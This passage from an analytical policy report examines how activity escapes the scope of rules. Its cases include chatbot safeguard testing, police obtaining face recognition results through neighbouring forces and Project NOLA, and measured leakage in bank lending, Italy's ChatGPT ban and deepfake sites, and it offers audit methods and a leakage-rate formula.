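| Customer service, business operations, productivity, research or technical help | The bot's *only* use is for these purposes | A shop's assistant that also offers friendly daily chats |
| Video game character | It sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct | A character that will talk about a player's problems at school |
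| Standalone smart speaker | It does not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to elicit emotional responses | A phone app with the same voice and a memory of past talks |

The first exclusion depends on use, so a shop needs to look at how customers use its assistant. The second depends on what the character is able to discuss, so a game studio has to test its character. The speaker exclusion depends on both the hardware and the assistant's behaviour. A company that moved its voice assistant from a speaker to a phone would lose this exclusion, but it would have duties under SB 243 only if the app met the main definition.

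SB 243 places its duties on the operator, the company that makes a chatbot platform available to users in California. If a small company builds a companion app on another firm's API, the small company is normally the operator. The model supplier may have an excellent suicide-prevention protocol in its own app but no duty under this law to provide one to the small company.

SB 243's business exclusion may leave some risk uncovered. A person in distress can write to a bank's customer service bot, and the law does not require the bank to have a crisis protocol. The exclusion is still defensible, because people are less likely to form a long emotional attachment to a customer service bot. A bank could cheaply reduce the remaining risk by adding a crisis referral.

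### Why treat business customers differently

A business often needs a model to handle material that a consumer app would block. A content moderation company has to classify abusive messages, and a hospital may need frank answers about overdoses. A developer also knows its users better than the model supplier does. Age checks that suit a public chatbot would be pointless in software that only a factory's engineers can open.

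Privacy is another reason for lighter monitoring of API use, because companies may send customer records or trade secrets that they don't want the supplier to read. Close monitoring would protect against misuse but expose more of that information. It is also less necessary if the supplier has verified the customer's identity, agreed the purpose in writing and can end the contract.

These reasons are weaker when a developer can sign up with only an email address and a payment card, because that developer may be one person experimenting at home, with no safety staff and no plan for handling complaints. They are also weaker when the finished product is for the public, because its users are consumers even though the supplier's customer is a business. A sensible rule would allow lighter safeguards for a verified business with a stated need, and require the operator of any public app to replace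 the protections that the API leaves out.

### A test plan for one safeguard

Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok's mobile app, website and X account using accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17. The app asked users to state their age when they signed up, but the website did not check ages at all. This approach is useful because testing only the app would have missed the website's lack of age checks.

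The same approach works for other safeguards:

1. **Define one safeguard and what counts as a pass.** "The product refers a user who mentions suicide to a crisis line in its first reply" is specific enough to test. "The product is safe for teenagers" is not.
2. **List the access points.** Include the website with and without an account, each mobile app, any version inside another product, the API with no system prompt, and at least one outside developer's app. Free and paid accounts need separate rows, as do countries with different restrictions.
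3. **Choose lawful test material.** Testers should use fictional details or their own photos, as the Reuters reporters did. They must never try to produce sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess even if AI made them. For that risk, they can review the company's records or leave the testing to a legally authorised body.
4. **Run the same tests everywhere within a day or two.** A company may change a safeguard overnight, as X did. Model answers also vary, so each test needs repeating. About 200 attempts at each access point give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10 and 20 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Ten attempts will reveal only a very large difference.
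5. **Record the conditions.** Note the date, country, account type, app version, model name and settings, including whether web search was on. Without the settings, a company can reasonably object that the testers had switched off the safeguard.
6. **Compare each failure with the rule or promise.** If the safeguard was supposed to apply at that access point, report a breach or a faulty safeguard. If it was not, look for a substitute rule before calling the result a scope gap.
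7. **Repeat the whole test after any fix.** Include the access points that passed the first time, because an update to one product can change another that shares its software.

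## Police use of face recognition through other organisations

Police who are barred from running a face recognition search can sometimes ask another organisation to run it. An officer emails a photo to a neighbouring force, a state agency or a private group and gets back a name. This is a scope gap only if the rule that binds the officer doesn't cover results from other organisations. If it does, using them is a breach.

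Face recognition software compares a "probe image", often a still from a security camera, with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones. A person then picks the most likely match. MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post that at least seven Americans, six of them Black, had filed lawsuits over wrongful arrests involving the technology. By then, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police from using it, according to the Security Industry Association, a trade group.

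### Austin

Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) bars the city from using face recognition for criminal investigations, law enforcement or surveillance. It also bars the use of "information obtained from such facial recognition technology". The resolution makes exceptions for imminent threats and for information that the city obtains inadvertently. Both exceptions require the City Manager's approval and prompt, full disclosure to the council and the public.

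MacMillan found that Austin officers nevertheless received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north. Leander had an account with Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images copied from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander at least six times explicitly asking for a photo to be run. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results although it wasn't clear that anyone had asked. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and one Austin detective wrote that the robbery unit had passed on that officer's name.

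A spokeswoman for the Austin police said neither the department nor city officials had authorised these uses and that the department would review them. The city said it had not known about the complaint, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

Each of these cases was a breach if an officer used the result in an investigation. The resolution doesn't mention requests, so an emailed request that Leander ignored might not have breached it. But one Austin officer replied to a set of photos with "That's him! Thank you very much", and the man in them was later charged with assault. The lack of a clear request in seven cases doesn't help the department, because even an inadvertent result needs the City Manager's approval, which the department says nobody had given.

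MacMillan's evidence came from public records requests and from confidential sources who shared documents. Requests made by phone or in person wouldn't appear in the emails, so 13 is a minimum. Other records are unlikely to reveal the missing requests, since investigators rarely mention face recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. The emails also can't show that the ban caused each request, since a force with no software of its own might ask a neighbouring force for help even without a ban.

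Clearview's terms forbid police customers from sharing their access outside their agency. This rule didn't stop the Leander officer, who ran the searches personally and shared only the results. In 2023 Clearview told customers it would restrict the export of results, partly because untrained recipients might make more mistakes, but the officer appears to have kept pasting images into emails.

### San Francisco

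San Francisco was the first US city to ban face recognition. City departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or information obtained from it, under the ban as amended in December by the Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019). A department that inadvertently receives a result does not break the rule if it did not request or solicit the result and logs it in its annual surveillance report.

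The police asked outside agencies for at least five searches in 2020 and 2021. Two officers sought help from a fusion centre, an office where several law enforcement agencies share information, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. The figures come from the department's own report to the city's board of supervisors, so they include only the cases that the department found and chose to disclose. The watchdog group Secure Justice gave the report to MacMillan.

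The department's spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. That makes San Francisco the clearest breach of the three main cases, although a defence lawyer could make two arguments from the ordinance's wording. The first is that the ban refers to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and the outside agencies used their own systems. This reading would leave the exception for unsolicited results with little purpose, since such results normally come from somebody else's system. The second is that the officers obtained nothing, because the searches found nobody. A committee recommendation from the City of Berkeley (2019) avoids this problem by adding "request" to the list of forbidden acts.

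Enforcement was weak. The department said its internal investigators had examined all five cases, but it would not say whether it had disciplined anyone, and the city imposed no consequences. The ordinance lets an affected person sue only if the city fails to correct a violation within 30 days of written notice, a remedy better suited to a continuing practice than to a search that took a few minutes in 2021.

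Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, described a practice that is harder to classify. He said the police commonly sent "be on the lookout" fliers with suspects' photos to other agencies, which might run face recognition unprompted and send back any match. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". A 2020 case shows how it could happen. The police circulated a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun, and the regional fusion centre replied with an identification from its face recognition software. The police said several officers had already recognised the man.

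The centre's director, Mike Sena, told the technology news site The Markup that the centre runs a face recognition search whenever it receives an identification request. An officer who knows this and sends the centre a flier has arguably solicited a search without mentioning one. An auditor should mark this route "unclear" and check whether the department logged the centre's reply.

### Bans that allow outside help

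The wording of other cities' bans left room for searches run by outside organisations. In 2021 The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reviewed 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get results from someone else.

| City | Results from other agencies | Results from businesses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Allowed | Not addressed | Ordinance excludes other governments' systems |
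| Boston, Alameda | Allowed | Not addressed | Wording similar to Pittsburgh's; officials' statements |
| Madison | Allowed | Allowed | Similar wording; police statement |
| Easthampton | Allowed | Not allowed | Police statement |
| Northampton | Disputed | Disputed | Police chief says both are allowed; an ACLU lawyer disagrees |

Pittsburgh's face recognition ordinance does not affect technology "regulated, operated, maintained, and published by another government entity". A Pittsburgh detective can therefore use a Pennsylvania state search without violating the ban, which is a scope gap unless the state's own rules give comparable protection. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ban under protest, said the city was already using face recognition through the state and called the bill "window dressing". Pittsburgh police later told MacMillan that the department does not use the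 technology.

A police chief's interpretation of a face recognition ban shouldn't settle whether the ban has a gap, as Northampton's case shows. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out that the city's ban forbids spending any resources on face recognition, including staff time. An officer uses staff time to read a face recognition report from another organisation, so on this interpretation the ban has no gap.

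The Markup's review covered what officials thought the bans allowed, not how often police used outside help. Its list is five years old, so an auditor should check each ordinance for amendments before relying on the list.

### New Orleans: the 2022 ordinance

New Orleans had already tried a broad ban on face recognition in 2020. The council passed it a month after The Lens, a local news site, revealed that the city's police had used the technology indirectly for two years by sending requests to Louisiana's state fusion centre, despite years of denials (The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). The ban also covered data that others had obtained with the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition legislation rolls on in New Orleans and Oakland*.

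In July 2022, after a rise in homicides, the council again allowed police to request face recognition searches through the state. The mayor's original proposal would have allowed searches for any crime, provided the city did not own and use the software itself (The Lens' *Mayor Cantrell moves to reverse bans on facial recognition* (2022)). The council limited requests to certain crimes, mostly violent ones. In August it added safeguards (The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022)). Police had to send the council quarterly reports on their requests, including whether each led to an arrest. A plan to require a judge's approval failed because the judges said they didn't yet understand the technology.

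The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) describes further conditions. Officers must send a still image of a specific suspect to the state centre, where at least two trained examiners must agree on a match. They may not use face recognition as a general "surveillance tool" to track people in public.

Police rarely used this route. Federal monitors counted 19 requests in 2023 (Biometric Update's *Project NOLA facial recognition back on table for New Orleans police*), and investigators complained that it was slow and often failed to identify anyone. City records show that it led to one arrest between October 2022 and spring 2025.

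### Project NOLA's alerts

Project NOLA, a nonprofit that the former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009, offered a much faster service. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on private property across New Orleans, and more than 200 of them can recognise faces. Lagarde began adding the face recognition cameras in early 2023, according to the Post. The city does not pay the group or have a contract with it.

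The cameras' software compared passers-by with a watch list that Lagarde kept. When it found a likely match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones, and officers went to find them. Lagarde said police could not search the system or edit the list themselves. But the list partly reflected their needs, because Lagarde took names from press releases and social media alerts by the police and other agencies (Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025)).

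One theft case shows how far this practice departed from the 2022 procedure. A detective investigating a snatched phone sent Lagarde stills from city cameras and asked for help finding the suspect. Lagarde used clothing recognition to find better footage, then face recognition to suggest a name. The detective matched the name to social media photos and got a warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later a camera in the French Quarter detected him and alerted police. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not face recognition. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video of the suspect, not for his location.

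The Post compared police reports, court records, internal emails and Project NOLA's Facebook posts, and linked the cameras to dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people who faced only nonviolent charges. None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests, but neither it nor the city keeps a full public list, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the alerts were wrong.

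### Did the ordinance apply?

Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in early April 2025 after a captain raised concerns. Project NOLA was told by email on 8 April to keep them off until Kirkpatrick was sure they complied with the law. The Post had been requesting records since February and published its story in May.

The department said through a spokesman that it "does not own, rely on, manage, or condone" officers' use of Project NOLA's AI. Some officials argued that police were only receiving tips. District attorney Jason Williams compared a call from Lagarde to one from a neighbour who sees a crime through the window.

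The comparison works for a single unprompted call, but it works badly for an app that officers installed to receive matches, and worse for a detective who supplies the photos. Even the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*, which is favourable to Project NOLA, lists a rule against soliciting alerts from outside providers. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said the arrangement violated the ordinance, and Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, reached a similar view for the Electronic Privacy Information Center. No court has settled the question, so the table gives probable answers.

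| Route to a match | Does the city's ordinance apply? | After the April 2025 pause |
|---|---|---|
| Detective sends a still image to the state centre | Yes; allowed on conditions | Open |
| Project NOLA alerts city officers' phones | Yes; probable breach | Paused |
| Detective asks Project NOLA to find a face | Yes; probable breach | Unclear |
| Project NOLA staff contact city police unasked | Unclear | Continuing in December 2025 |
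| Project NOLA alerts federal or state officers | No | Continuing in August 2025 |

Project NOLA's own conduct falls into a scope gap because the ordinance restricts the police, not private groups. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, pointed out that the group doesn't have to disclose matches that could be important evidence in court. The council's reporting rules had another gap. In August 2022 the council also ordered police to supply data on the video requests they made to two surveillance hubs, the city's crime centre and the state fusion centre. The ordinance did not list Project NOLA, which already had about 4,000 cameras in New Orleans.

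Constitutional law may partly make up for gaps in face recognition rules. Police need a warrant to follow someone continuously with technology, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that surveillance "by the community" would get around that protection.

### After the pause

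The pause closed one channel, but in May 2025 Project NOLA staff were still receiving the alerts and passing locations to police by phone, text and email. That month Kirkpatrick said police had used the technology to identify one of ten prisoners who had escaped from the city's jail. In December Lagarde told NPR that Project NOLA still sent police "unsolicited" tips, because it knew whom they were looking for.

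This is better evidence of substitution than the Austin emails, since the same group supplied the same kind of information to the same police by a different means. Nobody has published counts for each channel, so the amount of activity that moved is unknown. It's also hard to say how far the ordinance led police to turn to Project NOLA in the first place, because officers had used its ordinary cameras for more than a decade and live alerts were a new service that the state centre didn't provide.

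Kirkpatrick opened a review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests followed, how often the matches seemed wrong and whether officers had broken the ordinance. An auditor should ask for the review's findings before drawing up a new list of cases.

The city also had limited control over its unofficial supplier. In September 2025 Project NOLA cut off the department's remote access to its cameras because police had released footage of a homicide to a television production company. It restored access after meeting with Kirkpatrick on 4 November, but left the face recognition alerts off (Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*).

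### What the city council did next

Two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed to legalise live face recognition. Their ordinance would have allowed it for missing persons and for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*). Police could have signed a contract with Project NOLA or built their own system. The ordinance would have prohibited use for immigration enforcement.

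Thomas withdrew the proposal in September 2025 after several postponements, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The 2022 rules were still in force at the end of that year, and how they applied to unsolicited tips was no clearer. In Whittington's view, the city had "defaulted to a private model".

The New Orleans Police Department's undated draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would let outside organisations run searches only if they are authorised and have a written agreement. It would also let officers use face recognition to locate people, for example when there is a warrant for their arrest. A department policy can't override the ordinance, so an auditor who finds a final version should compare the two.

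In August 2026 the New Orleans council required quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026)), which are a different technology from face recognition. The same month, *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* in Current Affairs described Project NOLA's network as still operating.

### Federal and state access

A city's ordinance does not bind federal agents who work there. Lagarde told French that the US Marshals Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal firearms agency ATF kept their automatic alerts after the city's pause. So did a state police unit that patrols New Orleans. These agencies had their own access through Project NOLA, independent of the city's police, so a person on Bourbon Street could still set off an alert on one of their officers' phones.

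The main objection to a city-run system became that the federal immigration agency, ICE, could gain access through local police. Louisiana's Act 399, in force since August 2025, makes it a felony for local officials to intentionally ignore or reject a formal ICE request for cooperation. Rick Su, an immigration law professor, thought ICE could use the act to demand face recognition data from the police, despite the ordinance's ban on immigration use. At the time, a court-supervised agreement from 2012 protected the police department from most such demands, but the city and the state were both trying to end it.

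Lagarde argued that leaving the system with Project NOLA was safer because he would refuse to help ICE. The ACLU replied that ICE could subpoena the data. This is a legal risk, but French documented no case of ICE obtaining New Orleans face recognition data by either route. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who writes about police data, said it is very hard to wall off data once a government has collected it. New Orleans has since refused money from a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* (2026).

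Texas law similarly limits what cities can refuse. In a January 2026 memo, Austin's police chief explained to the council how SB 4, a 2017 state law, restricts the department's choices about cooperating with ICE (Davis, 2026, *Cooperation with Federal Immigration Authorities Under SB 4 (2017)*).

On 23 April 2026 Austin adopted the TRUST Act, a wider ordinance that covers number-plate readers and drones. Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers* (2026) reports that city departments need council approval before they buy, accept funding for or use many kinds of surveillance technology. To see whether the ordinance addresses the problem in Leander, an auditor should check whether "use" includes a search that another force runs as a favour. For federal access, the auditor should check who outside the department can query the number-plate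 data and whether each query needs a stated reason.

### The case for accepting outside results

Sena said another city's restrictions on its police would not make the fusion centre "just sit on" a lead about a murder suspect. If a detective has to ignore a correct name, a dangerous person may remain free. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Massachusetts governor Charlie Baker argued that such cases were a reason to keep the technology available.

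Austin's resolution already allows emergency use, but the City Manager must approve it and the public must be told, so there is still a record. San Francisco lets police receive a result they didn't request if the department logs it. The argument for accepting outside help is much weaker when nobody records that help, because a defendant then can't challenge the match and the council can't count the mistakes.

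### Signs an auditor can look for

These arrangements are often informal, so they can exist without a contract. New Orleans had no contract with Project NOLA, and Austin's arrangement with Leander relied on one officer's email address. An auditor should start with the records officers create in their ordinary work.

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Request logs | Another force's case numbers; searches with no supervisor's name; requests to bodies the rule does not authorise |
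| Emails and texts | Suspects' photos sent to the same outside officer; replies that contain an array of faces |
| "Be on the lookout" fliers | Recipients known to run face recognition on every photo; identifications that arrive soon afterwards |
| Mutual-aid and data-sharing agreements | Whether they include face searches, and whose rules apply to the results |
| Supplier accounts | Users from outside the agency; one user who searches for several forces; large exports |
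| Phones and workstations | Apps that show another organisation's cameras or alerts |
| Arrest reports | Vague phrases such as "investigative means" just before a suspect's name appears |

The draft New Orleans policy is a good model for a request log. Each entry would record the officer, the approving supervisor, the date, the crime, the case number, the suspect's age, gender and race, and whether a match or an arrest followed. The log would cover requests through the fusion centre or "any outside entity". An auditor should also ask for a log of unsolicited results, which San Francisco's ordinance expressly requires.

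The neighbouring force's records matter as much as the restricted force's own, because a search that Austin left out of its files might still appear in Leander's Clearview account, with the date and the photo. If the neighbouring force won't share its records, a public records request may work, as it did for MacMillan. A request may not work for a private group such as Project NOLA, which is outside public records law (Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*).

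Finding apps on phones requires a physical check or a list from the department's device management system. New Orleans police confirmed that some officers had installed the app for Project NOLA's cameras on phones and workstations, but Kirkpatrick did not know who made it. The maker was Dahua, a Chinese company whose products Congress has barred federal agencies from buying. With an inventory of installed apps, the department could have found the app and checked who made it before a reporter asked.

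Publicity can also reveal unrecorded searches. Project NOLA posted some of its successes on Facebook, so an auditor could have looked for each of those arrests in the department's reports to the council. Lagarde said the posts covered only a small fraction of the matches, and a police sergeant said they sometimes overstated the technology's role. The posts therefore give an auditor reason to check each case file, where the emails and warrant application may show how police first got the suspect's name.

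## How to tell whether activity has moved

The emails between Austin and Leander prove that face searches crossed an organisational boundary, but not that Austin's ban caused this. The same doubt applies whenever a unit outside a rule's scope does a lot of what the rule restricts. Before describing that activity as migration, an auditor has to exclude other explanations and then estimate how much of it the rule caused.

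### Four rival explanations

Suppose a city bans its police from running face searches, and a year later a neighbouring force is running far more of them than it used to report.

| Explanation | What may have happened | Evidence that separates it from migration |
|---|---|---|
| The activity was there before | The neighbour already ran many searches | Dated logs from before the ban |
| It grew everywhere | The software improved and most forces used it more | Counts from similar forces with no banned city nearby |
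| It only became visible | A lawsuit or new reporting duty exposed searches that nobody had counted | Records kept in the same way throughout, such as the supplier's server logs |
| Something else moved it | The two forces merged their robbery units | Dates of other changes; whether work outside the ban, such as fingerprint checks, moved too |

The baseline should use only logs from before the ban was announced, because people can act on a rule before it takes effect. If a council passes a ban in March that takes effect in June, a rise in activity in a neighbouring area in April may already be migration.

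General growth is especially hard to rule out for AI because the use of many AI tools is rising. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this problem for an Indian data law whose main provisions start in 2026–27, just as Indian firms are adopting AI. It recommends comparing these firms with firms that had AI but were not subject to the regulation. Comparing them with firms that had neither AI nor the regulation would make ordinary growth look like an effect of the law.

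The same work suggests comparing firms just above and just below a legal threshold. That probably wouldn't work for the $500 million revenue threshold in the US state laws on frontier AI, since so few companies train frontier models. It could work for a rule that applied to thousands of employers based on their size.

Written reasons help assess the last explanation. An email with the words "we can't run this here any more, could you?" would link a search to the ban in a way that a request without a reason would not.

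### Calculating a leakage rate

An auditor can estimate the leakage rate with this formula:

**Leakage rate = (rise in uncovered units − rise expected without the rule) ÷ fall in covered units due to the rule**

In an invented example, a ban cuts a city's searches from 200 a year to 0, and the neighbouring force's searches rise by 70. Searches in comparable towns rise by 30, so the auditor assumes the neighbour's would have risen by 30 without the ban. The auditor therefore estimates that (70 − 30) ÷ 200, or 20 per cent, of the city's searches moved to the neighbouring force.

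| Rise expected without the ban | Extra searches next door | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 30% |
| 30 | 40 | 20% |
| 50 | 20 | 10% |

The neighbour's count is the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is three times the lowest. An auditor should therefore explain how they chose the comparable towns and publish a range. If there were five such towns, with rises of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, a fair summary would be "about 20 per cent, plausibly from 10 to 30".

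The auditor can also use the same five towns for a placebo test, which repeats the calculation where no effect should exist. The auditor treats each town in turn as if it bordered the city with the ban, and compares its rise with the average of the other four. The largest gap is 25, for the town with a rise of 50. The real neighbour's gap is 40, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But with only six towns in the test, the neighbour would have the largest gap by chance one time in six.

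The denominator, the number of searches the ban stopped, is also an estimate. If robberies were falling and the city would have run only 160 searches without the ban, the rate is 40 ÷ 160, or 25 per cent. Leaving out a unit that ran displaced searches makes the rate too low. If a state agency ran another 20 uncounted searches for the city's detectives, the original 20 per cent should have been 30. If the detectives also sent photos to some of the comparable towns, those towns' figures would include displaced searches and hide part of the leakage, so it is safer to choose towns whose officers have no dealings with the city.

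A rate of 20 per cent means that 40 of the 200 searches moved and the ban prevented the other 160. It doesn't show whether those 40 were the riskiest, or whether the neighbour checked its matches less carefully. The auditor would have to read a sample of the case files to find out.

### A careful measurement from banking

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) measured a case of Goodhart's boundary problem in Britain. The rule was the minimum capital requirement, which limits how much of its lending a bank can fund with borrowed money. Capital such as shareholders' money usually costs a bank more than borrowing, so a bank with a higher requirement may lend less.

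From 1998 to 2007 Britain's financial regulator set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank, ranging from 8 to 23 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The requirements applied to British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' British branches, which followed their home countries' rules, typically a flat 8 per cent.

The quarterly data covered 104 regulated banks and 173 branches. The economists counted loans to non-financial businesses but not to households. They identified 132 changes in individual banks' requirements. Because these changes affected different banks at different times, the economists could compare many small tightenings and loosenings, whereas a city's ban provides only one event.

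Aiyar and colleagues first checked whether the rule affected the banks it covered. They allowed for changes in loan demand, using employment growth in the industries each bank lent to. When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points.

The second step was to see how the branches responded. For each branch, the economists built a reference group of regulated lending, weighted towards the industries the branch served. They used only the part of the group's lending that changes in capital requirements could explain, a technique called instrumental variables, because a slump in one industry could make every lender cut back together and so make a simple comparison misleading. The technique works if the requirements affected the branches only through their regulated competitors. It also helps that the regulator based requirements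 mainly on banks' systems and procedures, not on how fast they were lending.

When the requirements cut the reference group's lending growth by one percentage point, the branches' lending growth rose by about three. But the average branch was much smaller, with £630 million of lending against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. Adjusting for size and for the number of lenders of each kind gives the leakage rate:

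**3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33**

According to the paper, 32.9 per cent of the lending that regulated banks cut because of the rule reappeared at the branches.

The economists consider this a lower bound, because businesses could also borrow from abroad or issue bonds. The conversion is rough, since it relies on averages over the whole period. Some of the movement may also have been within banking groups. The paper mentions early results suggesting that groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain shifted loans from one to the other. *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (2014), by the same economists, examines this further and concludes that regulators would need international cooperation to stop it. An AI company with several affiliates could likewise move work between them without drawing attention.

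An auditor can't apply the one-third figure directly to AI. London already had 173 branches ready to lend, whereas a police force may have only one neighbour with the right software. At the other extreme, anyone can run a downloadable model without finding a willing supplier. The capital rule also made lending more expensive but did not forbid it, so the pressure to move was different from what a ban would create.

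Activity is also harder to measure in AI. A pound lent by a branch is comparable to a pound lent by a bank, but a face search, a model download and an hour of an agent's work have no common unit. AI models can also be copied, so activity can grow outside a rule without shrinking inside it. The study's method is more useful to an AI auditor than its result.

### Research on AI rules

No published study appears to give a leakage rate for a rule on AI. The closest research measures either attempts to get round a restriction or growth on sites where the restricted activity might have gone.

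Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries over the following week. It measured Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country, and use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. On a 100-point index, VPN searches were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and about 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by 9 to 10 per cent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

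The comparison with other countries makes general growth an unlikely explanation, and the timing fits the ban closely. But VPN searches don't measure ChatGPT use, and nobody counted how many Italians regained access. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, points out that the VPN figures cover all Italian internet users, not just the software developers it studied. It limits its main analysis window to the first week because people who got round the ban would make its effects look smaller. The Italian case is also closer to evasion than to a scope gap, because VPN users were still in Italy and using the blocked service.

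A second study concerns sexual deepfakes, which are fake explicit images of real people. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, shut down after losing a critical service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025.

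For each forum, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a mix of the site's other pornographic categories, weighted to follow a similar trend to the deepfake section before the vote. They then measured how far the deepfake section departed from that mix after the vote.

| Forum section | Extra posts a week after the vote | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake section of an unnamed forum | 737 | The rise began in mid-March, before the vote |
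| AI-generated images on a second unnamed forum | 103 | The label covers more than deepfakes of real people |
| 4chan's adult request board | 3,294 | With so few boards to compare, it would rank first by luck one time in ten |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events redistributed the activity instead of suppressing it. Their data strongly support the claim that it was not suppressed, because none of the three forums shows a sustained fall in this activity overall. The evidence that users moved from elsewhere is weaker. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week on average. Even if all its users had moved to the first forum and posted at the same rate, that would explain less than a fifth of the rise there.

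Better and cheaper image tools could explain much of the rest. The control categories were mostly ordinary pornography, which benefited less from those tools, so they can't show how fast deepfakes would have grown without the law. A deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act also fell in mid-March, just as the first forum's figures began to rise. The American law may also cover one of the three forums, 4chan, which has a US business registration and tells people how to request removals under that law. Growth there suggests that the law failed to deter people, which is a different problem from a scope gap.

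The clearest example of tracing individual items involves a company's rule. Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, tightened its content policy on 23 April 2025. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found that the next day a large batch of Civitai models advertised for harmful uses appeared on CivArchive, a site with no published content policy. In May, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users then organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and upload them to Hugging Face.

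The same models were on both sides of the boundary, and the motive was clear because CivArchive was set up to preserve models that other sites remove. But the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, which is too small a fall to give a meaningful leakage rate. Users had copied models to CivArchive, while developers kept publishing new ones on Civitai. Monthly downloads from each site would be a better measure of whether use had moved.

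Research on Grok has the opposite weakness, with a good count on only one side of the boundary. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations on X in which Grok made an image, from 19 February to 27 March 2026. About 3 per cent produced sexualised images of real people, almost all apparently without consent, so X's January restrictions had not stopped the activity even where they applied. The study has no count from before January and none for the standalone app or Grok.com, so it can't show whether users moved there.

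Just 170 repeat users accounted for 56 per cent of the cases. If those people used the same accounts on Grok.com, xAI could check whether their activity there rose on the days it restricted the reply account.

### Grading the cases

The table applies the same four questions to the banking study, the research on AI rules and the cases from earlier sections. "Measured" means counts and a comparison group support an estimate. "Traced" means records follow particular tasks or tools across a boundary but don't show how much moved because of the rule. "Opportunity" means a route was open, but no public record shows that the rule led anyone to take it.

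| Case | Same task traced? | Before-and-after count? | Comparison group? | Stated motive? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank lending | No | Yes | Yes | No | Measured: about a third |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | No | VPN searches and Tor use only | Yes | No | Measured attempts; use unknown |
| Deepfake forums | No | Yes | Yes, but a weak one | No | Measured rise; cause unclear |
| Civitai models | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Traced copying |
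| Austin police | Yes | No | No | No | Traced |
| San Francisco police | Yes | No | No | No | Traced requests; no matches |
| New Orleans after the pause | Yes, by a new channel | No | No | Partly | Traced |
| Total Information Awareness | Yes | No | No | Yes, in the funding law | Traced; Congress allowed it |
| Pentagon's change of AI supplier | Contract only | No | No | Yes | Traced contract; opportunity for the disputed uses |
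| Grok | No | Reply account only | No | No | Opportunity |
| OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Opportunity |

The number of "yes" entries in a row does not measure the strength of the evidence. The banking study has no stated motive and traces no individual loan, but it gives the best estimate because it has good counts and a sound comparison. A single candid email could prove the cause of one police search but would not be evidence about the rest.

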